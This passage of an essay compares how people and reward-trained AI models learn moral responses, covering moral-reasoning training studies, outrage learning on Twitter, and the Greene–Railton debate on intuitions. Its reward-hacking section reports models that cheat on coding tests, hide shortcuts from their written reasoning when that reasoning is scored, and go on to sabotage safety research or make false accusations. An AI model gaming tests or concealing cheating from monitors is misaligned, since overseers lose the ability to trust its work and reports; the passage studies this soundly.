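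New dilemmas may also resemble old ones. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on moral examples do well on a new case mainly when they have learned from a similar one. In one of their examples, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed fall under the same moral category, but their descriptions have little in common. They trained small models on correct answers rather than with rewards, so their results apply only indirectly to An and Du's.

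### Moral reasoning under pressure

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) combined the two approaches, training three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the prisoner's dilemma. Some got game points plus a moral reward for their moves, as in Tennant's experiment. Others got game points plus a score from 0 to 4 that another language model gave their moral reasoning.

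Singh then gave the models stories that each offered four possible actions. In one, the model had to decide whether to serve a wealthy customer or a poor family that couldn't pay for a sick child's medicine. Before some stories, Singh instructed the models to adopt a persona that dismisses ethics. Each action had a score for features such as harm and deception, and lower scores meant more ethical actions.

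For the main test, Singh used the largest model and 205 stories, and included hostile personas in a quarter of the training episodes. Singh gave one version of the model random rewards to check whether training with these personas was enough to produce resistance.

| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise with a persona | Score as a named fictional schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
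| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Reward for moral moves | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt, while the random reward made almost no difference. Even the trained models behaved much worse when they played a ruthless character from a well-known story. In an earlier test with 30 stories, the nine-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, but the results for the eight-billion-parameter model were too uncertain to show an effect.

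These results have some bearing on sensitivity to reasons. A child's need for medicine is just as important when a model is told to play a schemer, so a model that follows the moral reason should ignore the instruction. The trained models ignored it more often.

But the same training made the largest model worse at ordinary moral questions. Its accuracy on 200 questions from a standard benchmark fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent because its answers changed, not because they were garbled. If it had become better at recognising moral reasons, one would expect its accuracy to rise or at least stay the same. It may have learned a general preference for kind-looking choices, which would help it resist the personas but could lead it to answer wrongly when an act sounds bad but is fine.

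It is also unclear why the reward for moral moves worked. The largest model already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before training, so this reward had little to correct, and only 10 of 3,040 moves triggered it. Under the policy-gradient formula, a reward that hardly varies should change the model very little. Singh suggests that these rare signals may have been enough to steer the training, but accepts that a rare reward with no moral content might have had the same effect.

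The case for the reasoning reward is stronger, because that reward varied on every move and the random numbers covered the same range. Even so, the model may have learned the judge's preferences, and Singh didn't check the judge's scores against human moral judgments. The judge's scores hardly varied for an even smaller model with two billion parameters. Singh suspects that rewarding reasoning in small models may teach them moral language without changing what they do.

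### Decisive but pliable

In October 2026, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested whether a model that learns to argue better about morality also judges better (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each conflicted. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight answers each time. The same model then compared every pair of answers and picked the better argument. Each answer's score from these comparisons was its reward, and its advantage was that score minus the average of the other seven.

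As a judge of arguments, the model was reasonably good. When it preferred the same argument whichever it read first, its choice matched people's preferences 78.5 per cent of the time. But the training had mixed effects on its moral judgment:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
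| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options is morally irrelevant, so the first row is an improvement. The narrator's identity in a quarrel is also irrelevant, but the model improved very little there and often sided with whichever party told the story. It also became more willing to accept a user's description of the situation and worse at interpreting fables.

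Training had a clearer effect on how the model wrote than on how well it judged. The model used "must" and "should" much more often and "because", "though" and "even if" less often, whichever ethical perspective it was arguing from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one.

Its new consistency was also narrow. When it judged other people's arguments, it changed its preference more often if the arguments swapped places, up from 29.9 to 38.5 per cent of the time. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the untrained model changed its own verdicts only 2.1 per cent of the time, less often than the trained model did. So consistency across orderings is weak evidence that a model responds to moral reasons, though inconsistency is good evidence that something else is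 influencing it. The researchers ran each version of the training once and trained only one size of model, so larger models may behave differently.

### Stating the reason

In all these experiments, the model had to infer from a score what it had done right. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis, proposes telling the agent the reason directly. Its agent is a simulated robot, not a language model. The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into dangerous water or find someone already drowning.

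The robot has a separate reasoning unit containing rules that link facts to duties. For example, if someone is in the water, the robot ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it ought not to push them off. These are default rules, which hold unless a higher-priority rule overrides them. Once the robot has worked out its duties, other parts of the system make it comply, such as by blocking any move that would push someone.

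The robot learns the rules from a moral judge. Suppose it doesn't yet know that a drowning person is a reason to stop, and carries on with its delivery. The judge tells it that the person being in the water was a reason to rescue them, and the robot adds that rule. This is similar to a parent explaining "She's crying because you hit her" instead of just scolding. Reward can still teach the robot how to carry out a rescue, but it no longer has to teach the robot that a rescue is needed.

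In Dargasz's first experiments, the robot learned such rules and acted on them. In this small world it arguably has all three of Semler's abilities, since it detects a relevant fact, treats it as a reason and acts differently when the fact changes. Anyone can also inspect the rules to see which reason it acted on.

The hard part is choosing the facts and priorities. Someone has to decide in advance which facts the robot can recognise, which is easy for a bridge but much harder for chatbot conversations. The rules also leave out how likely each outcome is, and the robot will follow a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Dargasz considers a robot that learns to put rescue first and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. He suggests that this would arguably be justifiable, but most people who reject pushing the man in the footbridge case would probably disagree.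 Stating the reasons explicitly makes such a disagreement easy to see, but the judge still has to settle it.

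## Approval without the reason: online outrage and model shortcuts

Dargasz's robot has a judge who tells it why an act was wrong. Most learners get only approval or disapproval, and people may approve of something for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. This often happens on social media, where readers can like and share a post about an injustice within minutes, and may be responding more to how angry the post sounds than to whether its complaint is fair.

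### Likes and outrage on Twitter

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied whether likes and shares lead people to express more outrage later. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court nomination hearings. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane in 2017.

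The researchers trained a program to find outrage in so many tweets, using 26,000 examples that people had labelled. A tweet counted as outrage if its author was reacting to something they saw as morally wrong, felt an emotion such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them. The program matched the human labels 75 per cent of the time. When it replaced one of eight expert raters, the group's ratings were about as consistent as before. But it detects only the language of outrage, so it would label a fair accusation and a baseless one the same way.

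People whose outrage earned more likes and shares later expressed more of it. If the feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and colleagues argue that these small effects could add up over time and across a network, and that politicians with many followers may see much larger jumps in feedback.

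The researchers also looked for prediction errors by comparing each day's feedback with the average for the week before. When outrage received more feedback than usual, users in both groups expressed more of it the next day. When it received less, the Kavanaugh group expressed less, but the airline group showed no reliable change. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more readily than their absence.

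Likes had less effect on people who had been on Twitter for longer, as one would expect if they had already learned how much approval outrage brings. The simple update rule only partly explains this, because a user who is used to 5 likes should still react to getting 10, however long they have been posting, unless their learning rate falls with experience.

These are correlations, and the moral reason itself could produce some of them. If a scandal gets worse over two days, a user's angry tweet may earn many likes on the first day, and the user may have more to be angry about on the second. Brady and colleagues found that their results held when they accounted for events on particular days. This check works better for news that affects everyone than for a local story that matters only to one user and their followers.

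Users also expressed more outrage if their followers and the people they followed were more politically extreme, regardless of the users' own politics. Likes affected these users less. Brady and colleagues think that people who can see from their feed that outrage is normal have less need to learn this from likes. But outraged people may also seek out extreme networks, and we can't separate the two explanations using the Twitter data.

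### Choosing what to share

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, with 120 people in each, on a simulated version of Twitter. Volunteers first read 12 tweets from a network they had supposedly just joined. In one group's feed, nine of the tweets expressed outrage and had about ten times as many likes as the other three. The other group saw only neutral tweets. Everyone then chose 30 times between a tweet expressing outrage and a neutral one on the same topic, and saw how many likes each choice received.

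In the first experiment, tweets expressing outrage received more likes on average in both groups. In the second, each group received more likes for the kind of tweet common in its feed.

| Experiment | Feed | Tweets that earned more likes | Odds at the first choice | Rise in the odds of choosing the better-liked kind, per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 4.9 to 1 for outrage | 4% |
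| 1 | Neutral | Outraged | 1.7 to 1 for neutral | 10% |
| 2 | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 5.4 to 1 for outrage | 3% |
| 2 | Neutral | Neutral | 1.5 to 1 for neutral | 6% |

The feed affected what people chose to share before they had received any likes of their own, and the likes then changed their choices further. People also learned to share neutral tweets when those were more popular (last row), so the learning was not specific to outrage.

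Likes had less effect on people with the outraged feed, a pattern also found on Twitter. If likes work as messages, as a teacher's rewards often do, these people had less to learn from them because they already knew that others in their network approved of outrage. But a simple reward learner who already expected outrage to be popular would also have smaller prediction errors, so we can't tell from this result which kind of learning took place.

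Both tweets in a pair were about the same issue and took the same political side, so the moral reason to object was much the same whichever one a volunteer shared. The likes therefore taught volunteers about tone, which correlated with reward. This doesn't show that their moral views changed, because the researchers had told them to learn what the network liked and offered a possible bonus that depended on the likes they received. Someone who found the outraged tweets unfair might still have shared them.

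### Expressed and felt outrage

Brady and colleagues stress that they measured how much outrage people express, not how much they feel. Someone who learns that angry posts do well may write more angrily while judging events as before.

In 2023, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and compared their answers with readers' judgments. Readers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers reported. According to PsyPost (2023), people who often used social media for politics were more likely to overestimate outrage. In further experiments, a feed full of tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate made people think that the whole network was angrier and that expressing outrage was more normal there.

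Together with the earlier findings about norms, this suggests that outrage could spread through a network without anyone becoming angrier. Readers would overestimate how outraged others are, conclude that outrage is expected, and express more of it in their own posts. However, people who post might understate their feelings when a researcher asks, and these studies didn't follow a real network through the whole cycle.

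Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, rechecked the 2023 results and found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in three of the five studies. The effects remained after Carriere corrected the error, which makes the original analysis more trustworthy but doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 2021 study. Other researchers have found signs of reward learning in how often people post, rather than in what they say. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the idea on more than a million posts. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models of how soon 2,696 Twitter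 users posted again. The best models combined reward learning with habit, meaning people partly kept to their recent pace regardless of likes.

Turner and colleagues also point out a weakness in studies that link one day's likes to the next day's posts. Researchers can calculate this link in many ways, and it's hard to know which would reveal the learning process they want to study. This criticism applies to the Twitter part of the outrage study, but not to its experiments, where the researchers controlled the likes.

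Even if people only express more outrage, this can matter morally. Neuroscience News describes a study of online petitions in which outrage predicted how widely a petition spread but not how many people signed it. Language about helping others predicted signatures but not spread. A campaigner who learned only from shares would become better at attracting attention but not at getting signatures. But outrage can be the right response to an injustice, and likes may encourage someone to speak up who would otherwise have kept quiet. Brady and colleagues leave open whether amplifying outrage is good or bad.

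### Reward hacking

AI developers have a similar problem called *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race, much like the virtual dog that walked in circles to collect praise.

Today reward hacking often happens when developers train language models to write code. The model gets a reward if its program passes automatic tests. The developers want a program that works, but passing the tests only correlates with that. A shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem still earns the full reward. Such a shortcut is less serious than hurting someone, but it is a form of cheating, because the model hands over something that only looks like a solution.

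Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes refer to a shortcut there. Developers might therefore try to discourage shortcuts by penalising reasoning that refers to them.

The policy gradient makes it easy to see why this could backfire. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly one time in five, a shortcut always passes the tests, and mentioning the shortcut costs half a point:

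| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Training will favour the silent shortcut. A larger penalty would lower the open shortcut's score, but the silent one would still score highest. Parents who scold their son only when he admits to hitting his sister have the same problem, because he can avoid the scolding by keeping quiet.

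Google analysed a small training run in which the reward also depended on the model's written reasoning, and the results were roughly what this example predicts. The run was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

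If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how often the model cheated, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have greatly underestimated how often the model was cheating by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that scoring the reasoning made the model mention hacks less, although two small runs are not much evidence.

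Models can also learn to cheat silently without such pressure on their reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models with a common method that penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Some of the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

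As with the models rewarded for their moral reasoning, a change in what a model writes may not mean a change in what it does. Likes may also change what people tweet without changing how they behave. But researchers can ask people how they feel, and they can inspect the programs that coding models write.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that came from the company's real training and were open to cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although nothing in their training had rewarded this. Researchers call this spread from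 a narrow habit to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

Because a model uses the same parameters for every task, reward for cheating can change its behaviour elsewhere. In the human text it learned from, people who cheat often also lie and scheme. Making the model more like such a person in general may be one of the easiest ways to make it cheat more. Jose and Stastny likewise attribute the spread to the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct.

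The Anthropic researchers told the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the technique largely prevented it from becoming worse in other ways.

Other researchers have since repeated parts of this work on open models, with mixed results. Golechha and colleagues trained four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the extent to which this led to other misconduct varied. In the most affected runs of one experiment, the overall rate of misconduct was only 4 to 6 per cent. It was higher in a test where the model could benefit by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the rules, reaching 27 per cent in one run. The researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

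Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 coding problems with tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest work was unlikely to pass. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time, and scored higher for misconduct on unrelated evaluations. With inoculation, the models cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat.

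Inoculation is relevant to the parity reply because the rewards were the same with and without it. If a model learned only which outputs earn reward, a sentence about whether the shortcut was acceptable should have made little difference to its behaviour elsewhere. A child can learn from poker that bluffing wins without concluding that lying is fine, because the players have all agreed to it. Similarly, a model told that the shortcut was acceptable learned to use it with less effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

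This could mean the model is sensitive to reasons, since permission is morally relevant and can turn cheating into part of a game. Or the sentence may only have weakened a verbal association between shortcuts and villains.

Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments makes the first interpretation harder to accept. Before any reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and approved more of its own shortcuts. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in other ways than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

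If the model had really come to believe that shortcuts were acceptable, and that belief was what made inoculation work, the documents should have worked too. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about reward hacking without breaking the older association, and may even have strengthened it. But when they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances that the model didn't already associate with it, the models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. So it seems easier to give a model a new association than to override an old one.

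Inoculation may also be less effective than it seems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct so that it appears only in certain contexts.

### When someone points out the gap

People and models can both learn to produce whatever earns approval. Evidence that a model has done so therefore doesn't distinguish it from people, but it also doesn't show that either responds to moral reasons. A better test is what they do once they learn that the behavior that earns approval is no longer the one that moral reasons support.

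There is little direct evidence on outrage. Brady and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether users know how likes affect them, and whether telling them would change what they post. *Beyond Likes* (2025) proposes supplementing likes with feedback that invites people to consider a different framing or a more empathetic response. This would at least draw users' attention to something other than popularity.

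People can correct themselves using standards they didn't learn from likes, such as a sense of fairness that lets them see that their most popular post was also their least fair. Similarly, most people in the hostage experiment stopped following an arbitrary rule once it meant saving fewer lives, although some kept to it. Feelings may change more slowly than decisions. For example, volunteers still recoiled from pretend attacks that they knew were harmless.

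In one experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the shortcuts to the models and explicitly asked them not to use any, but the models still learned to use them.

Training kept rewarding the shortcuts after the instruction, and with enough reward a policy gradient will tend to override a request, so this reflects less badly on the models than it seems to. The people in the simulated Twitter experiment had a similar incentive. Telling them that the network rewarded anger and not accuracy would have given those who wanted the bonus a reason to share even more outrage.

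In a fairer test, researchers would tell the learner which feature had been earning approval, stop rewarding it, and then present new cases in which that feature and the moral reason favour different choices. They could test both people and models this way, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

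## Whether learned moral intuitions track moral reasons

People often sense that an act is wrong before they can say why. Such a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, is a moral intuition. If people learn some of their intuitions from reward, and those intuitions respond to moral reasons, they are a human example that supports the parity reply's origin claim.

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) defends moral intuition by arguing that the affective system, which produces feelings about good and bad prospects, is a flexible learning system. Greene (2017) replies in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that this kind of learning is only as good as the experience behind it.

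### How experience could educate an intuition

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) describes a learning mechanism, starting with research on rats. A rat that explores a maze builds a mental map of it. When the rat reaches a fork, activity in the map represents each path ahead, and while the rat rests, the activity represents short cuts the rat has never taken. Other mammals' brains track the size and risk of a reward separately, then combine them. Railton calls the result a causal and evaluative model because it represents what leads to what and how good or bad the outcomes are.

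He thinks children build models like this of the people around them. A child's predictions improve if she represents more than her own point of view. For example, even if an adult's favouritism benefits her today, she needs to notice it because the adult's favourite can change. In this way she comes to represent what helps or harms other people, and empathy makes those harms matter to her.

People can't inspect most of such a model and are aware only of a summary feeling, much as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule. An intuition could therefore respond to reasons that a person can't state. In an example of Railton's that Greene retells, a defence lawyer senses that she is losing the jury despite her strong evidence. She drops her detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins.

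Railton also discusses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn this but struggle to explain why. Railton rewrites the story so that the siblings play Russian roulette instead, and again nobody gets hurt. Here the objection is obvious, because they took a terrible risk for fun. People who condemn the incest may likewise be responding to the risk of psychological harm. This shows only that the intuition could be tracking a reason. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to convincingly remove the risk from the story and see whether people still condemned the siblings.

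The children Railton calls "independent vegetarians" are a better example. They refuse to eat meat from about the age of six even though their families eat it, so imitation and approval don't easily explain the refusal. They also mention animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. Some of Railton's other evidence looks weaker now, including the hill experiments with infants, which a much larger study failed to reproduce.

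### Beckoning and waving

Cushman's theory attributes the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge to a negative stored value for pushing. Railton is puzzled that this reluctance lasts. He flips the light switch out of habit on his way down to the cellar, even when he is going to replace the bulb, but he would lose the habit if the light stayed broken for weeks. Philosophers have thought about the footbridge case for decades, and pushing still seems worse to them than turning the trolley.

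This is weak evidence against a stored value. A philosopher who rereads the case doesn't actually push anyone and see five people saved, and pushing people in everyday life still has bad results.

Railton's new cases make a stronger argument. He put them to his ethics students, who voted anonymously with handheld devices:

- **Beckon:** A large man stands beside the track and can't see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step forward and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it hits five workers.
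- **Wave:** If you wave the five workers off the track, they will escape, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die.
- **Loop:** You can turn the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, but a large man standing there will stop it and die.
- **Bus:** A suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus as you and a large man get off. If you push the man into the bomber, both will die, but the passengers will live.

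He also asked how students would feel about a friend who had done each of these things, except in Loop. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

| Case | Should do it | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Loop | 90% | – | – |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

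Students judged beckoning and waving very differently, even though the two movements are almost the same and neither involves force. Most students approved of pushing the man in Bus, which is violent. So a stored value for the movement can't explain these judgments.

Railton suggests that people imagine what sort of person could bring themselves to do the act. Someone who beckons a man to his death exploits his trust, which takes unusual callousness. In Bus, everyone in the city faces the same threat, so pushing the man seems more like group self-defence.

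Disapproval of the act doesn't fully explain the distrust. About 41 per cent of students thought they should push the man off the footbridge, but only 21 per cent would trust a friend who did so as much as before, and none would trust the friend more. If the same students answered both questions, at least about half of those who favoured pushing would trust a friend less for doing it. Railton also cites studies in which people more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy.

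These were informal polls, and the students saw one another's results. With only 38 voters, the 58 per cent against beckoning could easily reflect an even split in opinion, although the 45-point gap between Beckon and Wave is too large to be chance. A defender of stored values could also say that people store a negative value for "luring someone into danger", which applies to Beckon but not to Wave.

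### Greene's argument

Greene says that he and Railton disagree mainly about emphasis. Both accept that intuitions come from sophisticated learning and that poor experience can spoil them. Railton himself points out that children pick up prejudices from the society around them, often including prejudices against their own group. Greene thinks these limits matter most in exactly the cases that moral philosophers want to resolve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

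1. A learned intuition is reliable only if the learner's experience was representative of the cases to be judged (good data) and the feedback matched what really matters (good training).
2. The footbridge case reverses the usual link between violence and bad results, so everyday experience is bad data for it.
3. An intuition can't adjust to this reversal at the moment of decision.
4. In public controversies, groups reward their members for sharing the group's views, which is bad training.
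5. So people should not rely on their intuitions in unfamiliar cases or public controversies.

Greene compares moral learning to fishing. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba. They also need a teacher who knows which fish are worth catching. This seems right, but no new case is exactly like the old ones, so the argument needs an account of which differences matter.

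In the footbridge case, the usual reason against pushing someone to his death still applies, because the man dies. The case is unusual because pushing him also saves five people. The aversion may therefore reflect a strong reason not to push, and go wrong only in how it weighs that reason against the five deaths. In the pretend attacks, by contrast, the aversion persisted even though nobody was hurt.

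But turning the trolley also kills a man, and few people recoil from that, so the aversion to pushing doesn't simply track death. It may track callousness, or the use of a person as a tool. Greene says that intuitions about such cases may give "the right answers to the wrong questions". This assumes, as consequentialists believe, that the right question is which act has the best results. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a tool would say that this is a reason not to push the man off the footbridge too, and that the intuition detects it.

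Greene accepts that some intuitions may come from models rather than stored values. He expects these intuitions to be inflexible too, because people can't consciously adjust them. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, for example, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong.

Railton gives an example of faster change. He asked students whether a driverless car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to avoid five pedestrians. At first 38 per cent said yes, and 66 per cent said they had imagined the scene from inside the car. After they saw that second result, support rose to 57 per cent, and a week later it was 63 per cent. But Railton recorded the students' answers, not their feelings, so the change is compatible with Greene's view that people can override their horror at pushing the man but can't make it disappear.

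*Step 4.* People with the same learning mechanism acquire opposite intuitions in different groups, so the mechanism can't guarantee good ones. Greene illustrates this by giving Railton's lawyer an opponent who reads the jury even better, plays on its racial fears and gets an innocent man convicted. Greene also says, less convincingly, that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half must be wrong. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, but if nine people in ten agree, perhaps only the tenth is wrong.

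New experience can correct a group's intuitions. Railton attributes the rapid growth in acceptance of gay people partly to heterosexual people finding out that they already had gay friends and colleagues. Greene agrees but thinks the case is unusual, because gay children are often born into families hostile to gay people, whereas racist white parents don't unexpectedly have a black child.

*Step 5.* If the first four steps hold, people have less reason to trust their reluctance to push the man, but it doesn't follow that they should push him. Greene thinks the argument favours consequentialism, because a planner values goals and works out from them which acts are good. But another of his examples shows that planners can also be badly trained. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison will eat it whether it acts from habit or plans its route to the food. Greene replies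 that the belief that happiness is good doesn't depend on the history of any particular act. It is therefore less likely to fail in one odd case, but it could still be mistaken or incomplete.

### What would decide between them

Greene thinks pushing the man feels terrible because pushing people has usually gone badly, while Railton thinks it's because people sense how callous someone would have to be to do it. Both accounts predict that most people will refuse, so an experiment to test between them would have to separate the movement from what it reveals about the person pushing.

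One test would have the man on the footbridge shout, "Push me! I can't jump!" The push is the same, but it no longer suggests callousness. It would favour a stored value if people recoil just as much, and a model if most of their horror goes as soon as they hear him. Another test would let people practise in a simulation where pushing someone always saves lives. A stored value should fade gradually over many trials, while a model could change as soon as people understood the new situation. Researchers would need to measure discomfort as well as verdicts, since people can override a feeling that hasn't changed.

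The two experiments could show what the intuition responds to, but people would still have to decide whether that is a moral reason and whether it is right to push the man.

### From a correlate to a reason

A response tracks a reason if it changes when the reason changes, and stays the same when only the reason's correlates change. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, describe a dog that reliably sits for its master but ignores the same command from anyone else. They would say its disposition to sit is strong but not very robust, meaning it appears in only a narrow range of conditions. Tracking a reason takes more than robustness, because the response must also stop when the reason no longer applies. The aversion to hammering a man's shin was robust enough to persist even after people learned that the shin was a plastic pipe.

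More experience doesn't by itself turn a response to a correlate into a response to the reason. Suppose the boy predicts how badly a blow will turn out by adding two weights, one for having a parent in earshot and one for hurting his sister. Both weights start at 0. After each blow, he corrects the weight of every feature present by 0.2 times the prediction error. He dislikes her crying, so each blow that hurts her is worth −1 to him, and for simplicity nobody scolds him.

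If a parent is always in earshot, both weights approach −0.5. Together they predict −1, which is correct, so there is almost no error left to learn from. A thousand more quarrels of the same kind would change almost nothing. The weights change only when the two features come apart:

| What happens | Prediction | Result | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| He swings a soft pillow with a parent in earshot | −0.5 | 0 | Parent: −0.5 to −0.4 |
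| He hits her hard with his parents in the garden | −0.5 | −1 | Hurting her: −0.5 to −0.6 |

If this goes on, the weight for the parent approaches 0 and the weight for hurting her approaches −1. He has learned to respond to the reason because his experiences were varied.

But this works only because he minds her crying. If he minded only the scolding, a more varied history would just make him better at learning when he could hit her without being scolded.

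So a varied history can turn a response to a correlate into a response to the reason, if the feedback follows the reason when only one of the two is present. These are Greene's two conditions, good data and good training. Even then, other correlates may remain. If his sister has always cried when hurt, the boy may have learned to avoid her crying rather than her pain, which will matter when he meets a child who suffers quietly. Experience can show that a response tracks a reason in the situations a person has met, but not in every possible situation.

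RLHF can fail in the same way when a harmful answer looks kind, because raters can't penalize harm they don't notice, just as parents can't punish a blow they don't see. More varied questions won't correct this unless the raters, or some other source of feedback, can detect the harm.

### What likeness to people can show

Greene's argument also implies that when a model's moral verdicts closely match human intuitions, the match is a reason to trust the model only where those intuitions are reliable. If people are wrong about the footbridge case because their experience misleads them, a model that agrees with them makes the same mistake. If the model's raters come mostly from one political or religious group, it may also learn that group's biases.

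This does not refute the origin claim, which requires only one good intuition that reward helped to produce. Greene thinks that intuitions serve people fairly well in everyday life, where the main problem is to stop individuals putting themselves first, and that they are good partly because of learning. His account supports the parity reply better than Railton's does, because he thinks people learn to avoid violence partly through punishment and the distress of victims, while Railton gives a larger role to prediction and empathy.

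The sensitivity claim is harder to defend, because it requires moral sensitivity to hold up in new cases, where Greene expects human intuition to fail. Even where people are reliable, a model could match their verdicts by tracking something that only correlates with the moral reasons. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition should give reasons to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it. Developers who appeal to their models' similarity to people should give the same kind of reasons.

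### Railton on artificial systems

In his 2020 chapter on artificial systems, Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust and reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. His case doesn't rest on likeness to human feeling. A machine could translate a wistful line of French poetry well without feeling nostalgic. He thinks it could similarly infer from people's behavior what they want or suffer, and give this weight for its own sake when making choices.

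Learning by prediction may supply the first part but not the second, because a good model of people is as useful for deceiving them as for caring for them.

Railton partly answers this by arguing that intelligence and ethical sensitivity may have a common root. Infants have to trust other people before they have evidence that trust is safe, or they could never learn whom to trust. Adults also learn most of what they know by cooperating. Similarly, driverless cars that share their data will learn to drive safely sooner than cars that don't. If general intelligence depends on cooperation, it might be impossible to remove a system's ethical sensitivity without making it less intelligent.

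The argument shows that a community of learners benefits from cooperation, but an individual can benefit by exploiting the others. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. The cars could also share data perfectly while giving no weight to pedestrians, who aren't part of the arrangement. Railton (2022), in *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, leaves open how far the methods that succeeded in strategic games and translation could help machines recognise moral issues and cooperate well.

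Railton also thinks that capable artificial agents should be able to suspend a goal when they see evidence that it is causing harm, much as three- and four-year-olds resist an adult's rule that seems harmful or unfair. This suggests a test of whether an agent tracks harm or only the approval that usually comes with avoiding it. Researchers could give the agent a kind of order it has always been rewarded for obeying, in a case where obeying would hurt someone, and see whether it refuses.

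## Whether reward-driven agents can be responsible

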